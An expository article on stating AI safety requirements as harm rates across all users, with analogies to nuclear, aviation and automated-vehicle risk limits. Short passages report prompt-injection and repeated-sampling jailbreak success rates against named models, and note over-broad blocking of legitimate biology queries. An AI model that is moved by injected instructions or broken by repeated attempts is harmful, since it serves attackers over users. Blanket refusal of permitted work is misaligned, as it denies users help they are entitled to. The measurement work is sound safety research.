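# Safety specifications stated as rates across all users of a deployed AI system

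## What a population-level safety specification says

A population-level safety specification limits how often an AI system causes harm, or how much harm it adds, across everyone who uses it. For example, a rule might allow at most one chatbot conversation in ten million to give a user practical help with a violent crime. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have used limits like this for decades. They are now relevant to language models too, because so many people use them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week in September 2026 (Rocha, 2026, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*).

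The argument for writing safety requirements this way is that the same answer can be harmless to nearly everyone who asks for it and useful to a few who intend harm. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's guide to how its Claude models should behave, gives the example of 1,000 people sending the same message, which asks what household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are curious or want to stay safe, and a few might mean harm. A rule that labels each pair of question and answer "allowed" or "forbidden" must treat all 1,000 alike, because the system sees the same words from each of them. The rule must therefore either deny the answer to the majority or give it to the few who mean harm as well.

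The wording of a request is only weak evidence of the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for identical technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. According to the paper, people who write policies for a model trained to refuse in this way must either block a whole field, such as virology, or leave users a way to get dangerous details.

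Anthropic faced the same choice in 2026 with its model Claude Fable 5. As the company explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), because misuse could be catastrophic, it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate many legitimate users. An update in August cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic also chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity, accepting that its filters would continue to block some benign uses.

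Suppose a share *m* of the people who send a message mean harm, an answer lets each of them do extra harm *H* on average, and everyone else gains a benefit *b*. Answering does more good than harm when (1 − *m*)*b* > *mH*. If one sender in a million is malicious, refusal makes sense only when *H* is about a million times *b* or more. Help with a mass-casualty weapon could plausibly do that much harm. Anthropic holds that some tasks warrant refusal even if only one user in a million is malicious, while others are fine even if most of the people asking have bad motives. It describes the model's responses as "more like policies than individual choices". A population-level specification goes further and states what the policy has to achieve.

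### The parts of a specification

Written out in full, a specification might read:

> In each calendar quarter, at most one in ten million of the public's conversations with the assistant through its app and website may contain a response that the agreed grader classes as actionable help with serious violence. Before release, the developer must show with 95% confidence that the system will meet this limit.

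Those two sentences specify a harmful event, a unit of exposure, a population of uses, a numerical limit, a period and a level of confidence. Changing any of these six choices changes the requirement, sometimes by a lot.

A specification needs a grader, the model or person that decides whether an output counts as harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a model that scores each response at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. A threshold of 0.5 would have raised the measured rates or left them the same, even though the models under test were unchanged. The choice of which kinds of output count as failures matters as much as the threshold. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared models on 90 shared prompts. Under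 one setting, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its responses. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but failed to refuse in 14.14%. The specification has to state whether incoherent text is a safety failure, because the choice changes GPT-OSS's failure rate by six percentage points.

The population is usually a probability distribution over inputs. The distribution of inputs a system receives in actual use is its deployment distribution, which looks very different from a set of test prompts chosen for difficulty. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) forecasts how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour will occur in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, as rates per 100,000 messages. A rate measured on one distribution may not hold on another. A difference between the inputs used in testing and those received in deployment is called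 distribution shift, and a release can itself cause it, because people bring new requests to a model that can do new things.

A population average can also hide variation within the population. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) varies the apparent intent behind a fixed task from benign to malicious, and reports that some models look safe overall but behave inconsistently across versions of the same task. A specification can guard against this by setting a separate limit for each group of uses.

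The period over which the rate is measured determines how much one bad day affects the result. For a service with a billion conversations a day, the specification above allows about 9,100 failures in a 91-day quarter. Suppose the system normally has 50 failures a day, half the permitted rate, and then a faulty update produces 4,000 in one day. The quarter's total is 8,500, so the system passes. Under a daily limit of 100, it would have failed that day with 40 times the permitted number of failures.

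Confidence, the last of the six, concerns the evidence and leaves the limit itself alone. In symbols, the limit is

$$R_T \;=\; \Pr_{x \sim D_T,\; y \sim M(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,h(x,y) = 1\,\big] \;\le\; 10^{-7}$$

where $D_T$ is the deployment distribution in quarter $T$, $x$ is what the system receives in one conversation, $M$ is the system, $y$ is what it produces, and $h$ is the grader, which returns 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The developer cannot observe $R_T$ before release. It can only compute an upper bound $U$ from tests, so the second sentence of the specification becomes

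$$U \le 10^{-7}, \quad \text{by a method for which } \Pr[\,R_T \le U\,] \ge 0.95.$$

A system might satisfy the first line and still fail the second, simply because nobody has tested it enough.

The elicitation probability $q(x)$ is the chance that one sampled response to an input $x$ is harmful. Angell and colleagues estimate it separately for each query. The population rate $R_T$ is the average of $q(x)$ over the deployment distribution, so it weights each input by how often people send it.

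A worst-case guarantee drops the weights and states that a system never produces a given bad outcome on any input in a stated set, or $q(x) = 0$ for every $x$ in that set. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), for example, defines a model as secure only if no query yields an output from the forbidden set. A single failure breaks the guarantee, even if the input is a string of nonsense characters that no customer will ever type. Some developers' rules are also absolute. Claude's "hard constraints", such as the one against helping to create bioweapons, hold whatever the user's instructions. But such a rule only instructs the model, while a guarantee would show that the model obeys the rule on every input. Other specifications fall between the worst-case and population-level types. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) considers a single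 prompt and a set of undesired responses, which leaves open how often anyone sends that prompt.

### Rates, expected harm and budgets

The specification above limits a harmful-output rate, the fraction of units of exposure in which the system produces an output that the grader classes as harmful. This kind of rate is the easiest to measure, but it counts every failure equally. For example, two services with equal exposure might each have 100 failures a day. If every failure on the first has a severity of 1 on some agreed scale, while the second has 99 failures of severity 1 and one of severity 1,000, the second does about eleven times as much damage at the same rate.

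A limit on expected harm accounts for severity, because it adds up probability times severity over all possible outcomes, usually for a year. Training methods already use severity in a similar way. Yuan and colleagues trained models with a reward that falls as a violation becomes more serious, and found that the remaining failures were less severe than those of models trained to refuse. A plain count of harmful outputs would miss that improvement. However, somebody has to assign the severities, and people may disagree about those more than about whether a response broke the rules.

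Expected harm still includes harm that would have happened without the system. Uplift excludes it by measuring the increase in expected harm compared with a world in which the system is not deployed. Instructions that anyone can find in a minute add little uplift, however alarming they look in a transcript. Uplift can be negative if the system prevents more harm than it assists. Glukhov and colleagues make the same kind of comparison on a small scale when they measure how well an adversary answers a dangerous question before and after consulting a model. They also show that harmless-looking answers can add up to dangerous knowledge, so a harmful-output rate of zero does not imply zero uplift.

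Companies often use "uplift" more narrowly. When Anthropic writes that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", it means capabilities that the person could not get elsewhere. Estimating the added harm from those capabilities requires further estimates, such as how many people would try to use them and how many would succeed. No one can observe the world without the deployment, so a limit on uplift always depends on a model of that world.

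A risk budget is a total amount of acceptable risk, to be divided among hazards, systems or periods. It differs from a rate most clearly when use grows. A limit of one in ten million permits 36,500 failures a year at a billion conversations a day, and 73,000 if traffic doubles. A budget of 36,500 a year stays where it is, so the doubled traffic forces the permitted rate down to one in twenty million. A company that launches a second product under the same budget has to take the new product's share from the first. (Who sets the total, and by what argument, is a separate matter from the form of the limit.)

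### Scale and the unit of exposure

A billion conversations a day is a realistic figure. ChatGPT was already receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, a number that OpenAI confirmed and TechRound reported. The expected number of failures equals the volume of use times the probability of failure, a calculation that *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* also uses. At one failure in ten million, a billion conversations a day would produce 100 failures a day, or roughly one every fourteen minutes.

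Whether that sounds safe depends a good deal on the unit. Assume, for illustration, that the billion conversations come from 500 million people who hold two each day, that a conversation contains five responses, and that a failed conversation contains one harmful response. The same system then has all of these failure figures at once:

| Counted per | Figure |
|---|---|
| Response | 1 in 50 million |
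| Conversation | 1 in 10 million |
| User, over a year | about 1 in 13,700 |
| Day, whole service | 100 failures |
| Year, whole service | 36,500 failures |

The top and bottom rows are both accurate, but a press officer would presumably quote the top one and a critic the bottom one. Transport safety has the same problem because analysts can count deaths per journey, per hour or per kilometre, and flying compares much better with other travel per kilometre than per journey.

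The choice of unit can reverse a trend. Laird, in *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health*, discusses an example from the risk analysts Crouch and Wilson. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mining fell from 1.15 to 0.42 per million tons of coal but rose from 1.33 to 1.81 per thousand miners. Machines had replaced most of the workforce, which shrank from 483,000 to 144,000 while output grew a little. Crouch and Wilson thought deaths per ton were the more appropriate measure from a national point of view and deaths per worker were more relevant to a labour leader. Laird objects that this ranking is itself a moral claim, because it makes the distribution of risk a secondary concern.

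Something similar can happen with a chatbot. Data that OpenAI published in 2026 show people sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. If the failure rate per message stays constant, the daily risk to each of these users rises by half while the developer reports no change. In the example above, a yearly risk of 1 in 13,700 would become about 1 in 9,100. A developer could also lower its failure rate per conversation without preventing any harm. If it added a billion trivial exchanges a day that never go wrong, the 100 daily failures would remain, but the rate would fall to one in twenty million.

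The choice of unit affects the failure rate even more for agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. At one failure per million calls, a task of 300 calls fails about once in 3,300 attempts. The per-task rate is the useful one for a customer who hands over whole tasks.

Expected counts invite one more misreading. A million queries at a failure rate of one in a million give one expected failure, and it is tempting to conclude that a failure is bound to occur. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

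$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$$

so on 37% of days with that much traffic nothing goes wrong, and on about 26% there are two failures or more. Angell and colleagues blur this point in a footnote, where they approximate the probability of at least one failure by the expected number and arrive at 1. The shortcut works only when the expected number is far below one. At 100 expected failures a day the distinction stops mattering in practice, because a day without any would be astronomically unlikely.

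The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent, which the average doesn't require. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* lists independence among the assumptions behind its multiplication, but the expected count needs only the right average rate. If a shared fault caused all of a year's 365 failures in a single week, the average would still be one a day, but the other 358 days would have no failures.

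## What a population rate implies about the worst case and about any one user

If a developer could prove that its assistant never gives actionable help with serious violence, whatever anyone types, the harmful-output rate would be zero in every population of users. If the proof covered only a stated set of inputs, the rate could be no higher than the share of use that falls outside that set.

A population rate implies much less about the worst case than a worst-case guarantee implies about the rate. Even if the rate is zero in one population, the system may still fail on inputs that nobody in that population sends. Only a rate of zero in every conceivable population would be a worst-case guarantee, because for any message there is a conceivable population in which everyone sends it. Real specifications allow a rate slightly above zero, and a few simple inequalities give the most that anyone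 can infer from it.

### What a low rate rules out

Call the permitted rate $\varepsilon$, and let a group of users account for a share $w$ of all conversations. The overall rate is a weighted average of the group's rate $R_G$ and everyone else's, so

$$w R_G + (1-w) R_{\text{other}} \le \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad R_G \le \frac{\varepsilon}{w}.$$

The group reaches this ceiling when nobody else has any failures. With a limit of one in ten million and a billion conversations a day, the ceilings are:

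| Group's share of use | Group's conversations a day | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | every conversation |

A person who has two conversations a day has a share of two in a billion, so $\varepsilon/w$ is 50. No rate can exceed 1, so the limit by itself guarantees that person nothing. The earlier figure of about 1 in 13,700 per user per year is correct for a user picked at random, but it may be badly wrong for someone who knows that their circumstances are unusual.

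The same reasoning covers changes in use. Let $D$ be the original distribution of inputs and $D'$ a new one in which no event has more than $K$ times its original probability. If the elicitation probabilities $q(x)$ stay the same, then

$$R' = \sum_x D'(x)\,q(x) \;\le\; K \sum_x D(x)\,q(x) \;\le\; K\varepsilon.$$

If a news story makes some kinds of request up to 50 times more common, a rate of one in ten million can rise to at most one in 200,000. The subgroup bound is a special case of this limit, because looking only at a group with share $w$ multiplies the probability of its inputs by $1/w$.

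When the new distribution contains inputs that the original lacked, $K$ is infinite and the bound gives no information. Figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6 show how much a failure rate can change between settings. They concern prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. VentureBeat reported that the attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, although any finite multiple of the success rate observed in the coding environment is zero.

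By Markov's inequality, a population rate limits the share of use that can come from high-risk inputs. Inputs with an elicitation probability of at least $t$ contribute at least $t$ times their share of use to the overall rate, so their share can be at most $\varepsilon/t$. If the overall rate is one failure in ten million, at most one conversation in 100,000 can start from an input with at least a 1% chance of producing harm, and at most one in five million from an input with at least a 50% chance. On a service with a billion conversations a day, the second limit still allows 200 such conversations a day.

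To exclude such inputs altogether, the permitted rate would have to be below $t$ times the probability of the rarest input. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive $10^{500}$ different messages of 100 tokens, so some of them must have a probability of $10^{-500}$ or less. The limit would still have to be very low if we considered only messages that people really send. A message that arrives once a year, among 365 billion conversations, has a probability of about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$. To exclude an even chance of harm from that one message, the rate would have to be below $1.4 \times 10^{-12}$, which is half a failure a year across the whole service.

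Good behaviour on similar messages also provides little reassurance. Angell and colleagues found that even innocently rewording a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Many attempts by one user

A small elicitation probability protects well against someone who asks once. If a user sends the same input $k$ times and the system samples each response afresh, the chance of at least one harmful response follows the same formula as the chance of at least one failure in a day's traffic:

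$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

For $q$ = 1 in 1,000, that gives 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000.

Angell and colleagues measured the effect in five openly available models, using 313 harmful queries with no tricks to get around the models' training. They first took one response per query, choosing the most probable token at each step. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. The researchers then sampled 10,000 responses to every query. Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the queries and Qwen to 63.9%, a difference the first test had not shown. For Olmo-3-7B, the share of queries answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

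A service can stay within a population rate despite a good deal of this persistence. If 100 people each send a request with $q$ = 1 in 1,000 a thousand times in one day, they hold 100,000 conversations, or 0.01% of that day's billion, and can expect 100 harmful responses between them. If nobody else has a failure, the service is exactly at its limit of one in ten million, while about 63 of the 100 people get at least one harmful response. A limit on the number of *users* who obtain a harmful response would reveal this, as would a rule that counts all of one person's attempts at the same thing as a single unit of exposure.

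Success rates averaged over many different attacks rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula suggests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. If every attack had the same 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, the formula would give 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100. For Opus 4.6, in the graphical setting described above, the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

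*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the slower rise. In data from attacks on several companies' models with 159 harmful prompts, each prompt followed the formula when taken alone, but $q$ varied widely between prompts. The easy ones broke within a few attempts, and the average then depended on prompts with a tiny chance of success per attempt. If the density of prompts near $q = 0$ behaves like $q^{\,b-1}$, the share still unbroken after $k$ attempts shrinks only like $k^{-b}$, far more slowly than the exponential decline for a single prompt. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt broke within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no resistant prompts to slow the average.

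The flattening curve is only partly good news for safety, because it describes someone who sticks to one randomly chosen prompt. An attacker who can reword the request, or settle for a different one, will look for prompts with a high $q$.

### Limits between the average and the worst case

Several kinds of limit are stricter than an average and weaker than a guarantee about every input. A quantile limit, which financial analysts call value at risk, requires all but a stated share of outputs to stay at or below some severity. For example, it might require 99% of responses to score 1 or less on a scale of harm, with no restriction on the remaining 1%. Suppose two systems each produce 1,000 responses, of which 950 score 0. The other 50 all score 1 on the first system, while on the second 49 score 1 and one scores 100. Both systems meet the limit because at least 99% of their responses score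 1 or less.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average severity within the worst share of outcomes. Over the worst 1% of responses, it is 1 for the first system and 10.9 for the second. If $L$ is the severity and $\alpha$ the share of outcomes in the tail, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

where the best choice of $\eta$ is the severity that marks the start of the tail. The limit reduces to an ordinary average at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero.

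*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make a language model meet a CVaR limit without retraining it. The procedure samples several candidate answers, discards any that an automatic scorer rates above a threshold, and returns no answer if none are left. It sets the threshold using human-rated examples, so that an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of the human ratings stays below the limit. With enough examples, this works even if the automatic scores often differ from the human ratings, though a bad scorer leads to more prompts going unanswered. The rated prompts must also come from the same distribution as those in use. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement with a method that updates as results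 arrive. Its guarantee covers the CVaR over a long run, so the CVaR could still exceed the limit in the first week.

Ranking models by their worst results instead of their averages made little difference in *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), which scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. In its summary table, the average score and the CVaR of the worst 5% put the models in the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. The table therefore gives little support to the paper's argument that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail. The worst 5% also amounts to only about 45 prompts, and these are far less rare than the one-in-ten-million events that a strict specification concerns.

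CVaR is another form of the subgroup bound. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider every group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population. They show that the highest average loss in any such group is the CVaR of the expected loss given the attributes that define the groups. For a binary harm with overall rate $\varepsilon$, this can be as high as $\varepsilon/\alpha$, as in the table above.

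The result also gives an easy-to-interpret version of a distributionally robust bound, which is a limit that must hold for every distribution within some distance of the tested one. Researchers have defined that distance in many ways, and Li and colleagues complain that most of the definitions are mathematically convenient but hard to interpret. A density ratio of at most $K$ is easier to understand because it covers exactly the groups that make up at least $1/K$ of current use.

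A classifier can withstand nearly all small random changes to most images and still fail on almost every image when an attacker chooses the change. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) develops probabilistic robustness, which applies a tolerance to each input separately. An image counts as robust if the classifier is right on all but a share $\rho$ of small random changes to it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the paper's method made 88.55% of images robust to 99% of changes, against 82.90% for the best competing method. When an attacker chose the changes, its accuracy was 0.71%, while the competing method's was 50.02%.

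In a simplified setting, Robey and colleagues prove that the accuracy a classifier must give up for robustness shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows, for any tolerance $\rho$ above zero but not for $\rho = 0$. *PRBench* (2025) later introduced a standard benchmark for the measure, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) introduced a cautious estimator for cases where the distribution of changes is unknown.

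A specification for a chatbot could borrow the idea by requiring that at most a share $s$ of conversations start from an input with $q(x) > \rho$. The overall rate is then at most $s + \rho$. With $s$ at one in 100 million and $\rho$ at one in 20 million, the overall rate would be below one in ten million. The service also could not meet the limit if it did very badly on a few popular inputs, even if it were perfect on the rest.

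### Differential privacy as a comparison

Differential privacy, a widely used standard for publishing statistics about sensitive data, is a worst-case definition that permits a small, measured amount of leakage. In the form given by Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, a procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

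$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\lambda}\,\Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta.$$

The factor $e^{\lambda}$ plays the same role as $K$ above, limiting how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. The condition does not average over people, so someone with a very unusual record gets the same protection as everyone else.

Each release uses some of the allowance. In the simplest case, where $\delta = 0$, the values of $\lambda$ add up. One release with $\lambda = 0.1$ can raise the probability of a result by about 10%, but 100 such releases total 10, which allows the probability to rise by a factor of about 22,000. The data holder therefore sets a total in advance and stops publishing when it is reached. A privacy budget limits each person's exposure, but all 36,500 failures in an AI service's yearly risk budget could fall on one town.

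Guarantees this strong are hard to keep useful. Swanberg and colleagues point out that at many settings used in practice the formal guarantee is nearly vacuous, although the best known attacks fail under slightly more realistic conditions. They derive a bound that depends on the attacker's chance $p$ of succeeding without seeing the published result. With $\delta = 0$, the chance after seeing it is at most

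$$\frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda} - 1 + 1/p}.$$

At $\lambda = 5$, an attacker choosing between two equally likely possibilities could be right 99.3% of the time, while one guessing a secret with a prior chance of one in a million would succeed at most about once in 6,700 attempts. The second number is more useful, but it depends on an assumption about what attackers already know, much as a population rate depends on an assumption about what people type.

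### Harm concentrated on a few users

A population average can hide serious harm to a small number of people, which is an obvious objection to population-level limits. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, looked for such harm in advice on health and personal finance. They used Reddit posts to write questions that anyone might ask, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields invented profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

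Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When the judge knew that the user was highly vulnerable, the same answers scored about 3, "somewhat unsafe", for all three models and both subjects. Scores for users of low vulnerability stayed at 5 or rose towards 6. In one case, the question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer gave ordinary advice, a calorie deficit and weighing oneself once or twice a week, but the user in the profile was a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer mentioned a history of disordered eating only at the very end.

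Real users might supply the missing facts themselves, so the researchers added one, three or five details from the profile to each question. It made no significant difference whether they used the details that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they would be most likely to mention. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, which left a gap of about one point.

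The size of the gap is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's ratings against those of human experts, and they wrote only three profiles for each level of vulnerability on each theme. When the judge was given a profile, its instructions also allowed it to score highly vulnerable users one point lower than its other rules suggested, and users of low vulnerability one point higher, so up to half of the two-point drop could come from the instructions. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because the weight-loss advice is plainly worse for that teenager than for most people.

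The study also shows a gap in the formula for the harmful-output rate. The grader $h(x,y)$ takes only the input and the output, so it rates the same answer to the same question identically for every user. To detect this kind of harm, it would need the user's circumstances as a third argument. Even then, an average could hide the problem. If 5% of users were highly vulnerable and their answers scored 3 while everyone else's scored 5, the mean would be 4.9.

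The usual reply is to set separate limits for subgroups, which requires a lot of testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below $\varepsilon$ takes about $3/\varepsilon$ tests without a failure. A limit of one in 100,000 for a single group therefore needs 300,000 clean tests, and 20 groups need six million. To have 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold at once, each must be shown with higher confidence, and the total rises to about 12 million. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a large study of medical prediction models, had this problem. Its subgroups were small and the events rare, so its estimates were imprecise and may have hidden real differences.

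A developer could tighten the overall limit instead. An overall rate of one in ten million ensures a rate of at most one in 100,000 in any group that makes up 1% of use. Showing that a system meets this limit takes 30 million clean tests, compared with 12 million for 20 named groups. But the tighter limit protects every group of that size, including those nobody thought to name.

Naming the right groups is difficult. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, and the people at greatest risk may share several of them. Li and colleagues describe a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, whose errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. Their method avoids naming groups by estimating expected loss from recorded attributes and then averaging it over the share $\alpha$ of people for whom it is highest. But a chatbot's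 developer often doesn't know those attributes. The question about losing weight didn't mention the user's age or illness, so sorting conversations by their text would not have put hers in the right group.

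## How the acceptable level of risk is chosen and divided

The limit of one harmful conversation in ten million has only been an example so far, and a real specification needs a reason for its number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed how regulators in other industries chose their limits. Some looked at risks that people already accept, such as driving, and a few systematically analyzed costs and benefits. Most appear to have copied the limits of another industry or country.

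That may be why so many regulators accept the same one-in-a-million yearly chance of death for an individual. They agree much less about large accidents. The yearly probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

### Background risk and the US nuclear safety goals

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical objectives that set the acceptable risk from reactors relative to the risks people already face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If five people in 10,000 die in accidents each year, the first objective limits the risk to five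 in ten million per year.

According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, the Commission thought 0.1% was low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern, but added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. A limit set relative to other risks also changes when those risks change. If road deaths doubled, the permitted risk from reactors would rise even if nothing about the reactors had changed.

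The objectives are precise but have limited legal force. NRC staff have written that the 1986 policy statement "was not a regulation", and the Commission later told them to describe the safety goals as goals and not limits. In 1990 the Commission decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain for numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards. The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge its own rules, for example when considering whether a new requirement would improve safety enough to justify imposing it on existing plants.

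Nobody can directly observe a risk of five in ten million per year, so the NRC also set targets for events that engineers can analyse more easily. Two of these were a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 reactor-years and at most a one-in-ten chance that the containment fails once the core has been damaged. A third guideline was that a large release of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. NRC staff spent years trying to define "large" and concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent. The Commission let them stop. A developer that replaces a limit on harm with a limit on harmful outputs could similarly make the new limit much stricter or much looser than the one it replaces.

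Part 53, a new licensing route for reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026. It requires applicants to show an appropriate level of safety using risk metrics that the NRC finds acceptable (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). During the consultation, one member of the public asked for the 0.1% objectives to go into the rule, and another asked for a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The NRC (2026) rejected both requests, replying that the objectives are one acceptable approach and that applicants may propose others.

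### An absolute limit in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration says in a 1988 circular, which Koessler and colleagues cite, that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. This figure is guidance, and the binding regulation gives no number but requires such failures to be "extremely improbable".

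AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on the equivalent rule, explains the one-in-a-billion figure. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of them. Regulators therefore wanted new designs to have at most one serious accident from system failures in ten million flight hours. They assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures, and divided the limit equally among them, which allows each at most once in a billion flight hours.

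The per-failure limit therefore combines past experience with a round guess about the number of hazards. If a design had 1,000 potential catastrophic failures, each exactly at its limit, the aircraft would average one catastrophe per million hours, ten times the intended overall rate. European rules also prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Part 53 has a similar safeguard. For a broad class of accidents, applicants may not rely exclusively on one engineered feature or one human action, according to Morgan Lewis. These rules give some protection if the probability estimates are wrong.

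### Comparison with a human driver

The natural comparison for automated driving is human driving. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires them to be free of "unreasonable risk", defined as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations.

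The regulation is binding, but a footnote to Annex II gives only an indicative criterion of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation, which "could be considered" when such systems enter the market. The figure is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use a different metric if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

A March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), does not change the figure in Annex II. It revises some definitions and parts of Annex III, and adds an Annex V on automated valet parking. Since 2022, a small-series scheme has limited manufacturers to registering 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. The amendment prepares for larger fleets by lifting that limit in stages, starting with valet parking.

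At a fixed rate, the permitted number of deaths grows with use. If each vehicle operates for ten hours a day, a limit of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour allows about one death every two years for 1,500 vehicles and 365 deaths a year for a million.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argues that being safer than the average human driver does not make such a vehicle safe enough. He makes this case in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and, with the legal scholar William Widen, in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

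Part of the objection concerns the baseline. Average figures for human drivers include people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so a machine could beat the average and still drive worse than a careful, sober person. Older cars without modern safety equipment also raise the human death rate, which could make a new automated car seem to drive more safely than it does. And deaths are so rare per mile that a company may have to deploy its vehicles long before it can show that they meet even this standard.

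Koopman also objects to treating safety as a single total. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated vehicles would kill 60 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 120 to 100, but deaths would double among pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the vehicles. Koopman would count that transfer of risk as a safety problem in its own right, and negligent driving as another. A person who runs a red light and kills someone cannot escape liability by pointing to years of good driving, and Koopman sees no reason to excuse a manufacturer because its fleet has a good average safety record.

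The main reply is that delay leads to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, modelled the effects of allowing automated vehicles in the United States once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all of the scenarios, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. Kalra and Groves assumed that vehicles would improve after introduction, partly because companies would learn from driving on real roads.

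This answers someone who wants to wait for near-perfection, but it does not address the additional pedestrian deaths. A regulator could accept a modest improvement in the average and still require that no group of road users be worse off. These two positions conflict only when protecting every group would delay a vehicle that would save lives overall. Someone then has to judge whether 20 fewer deaths in total justify 20 more among pedestrians, which accident statistics cannot settle.

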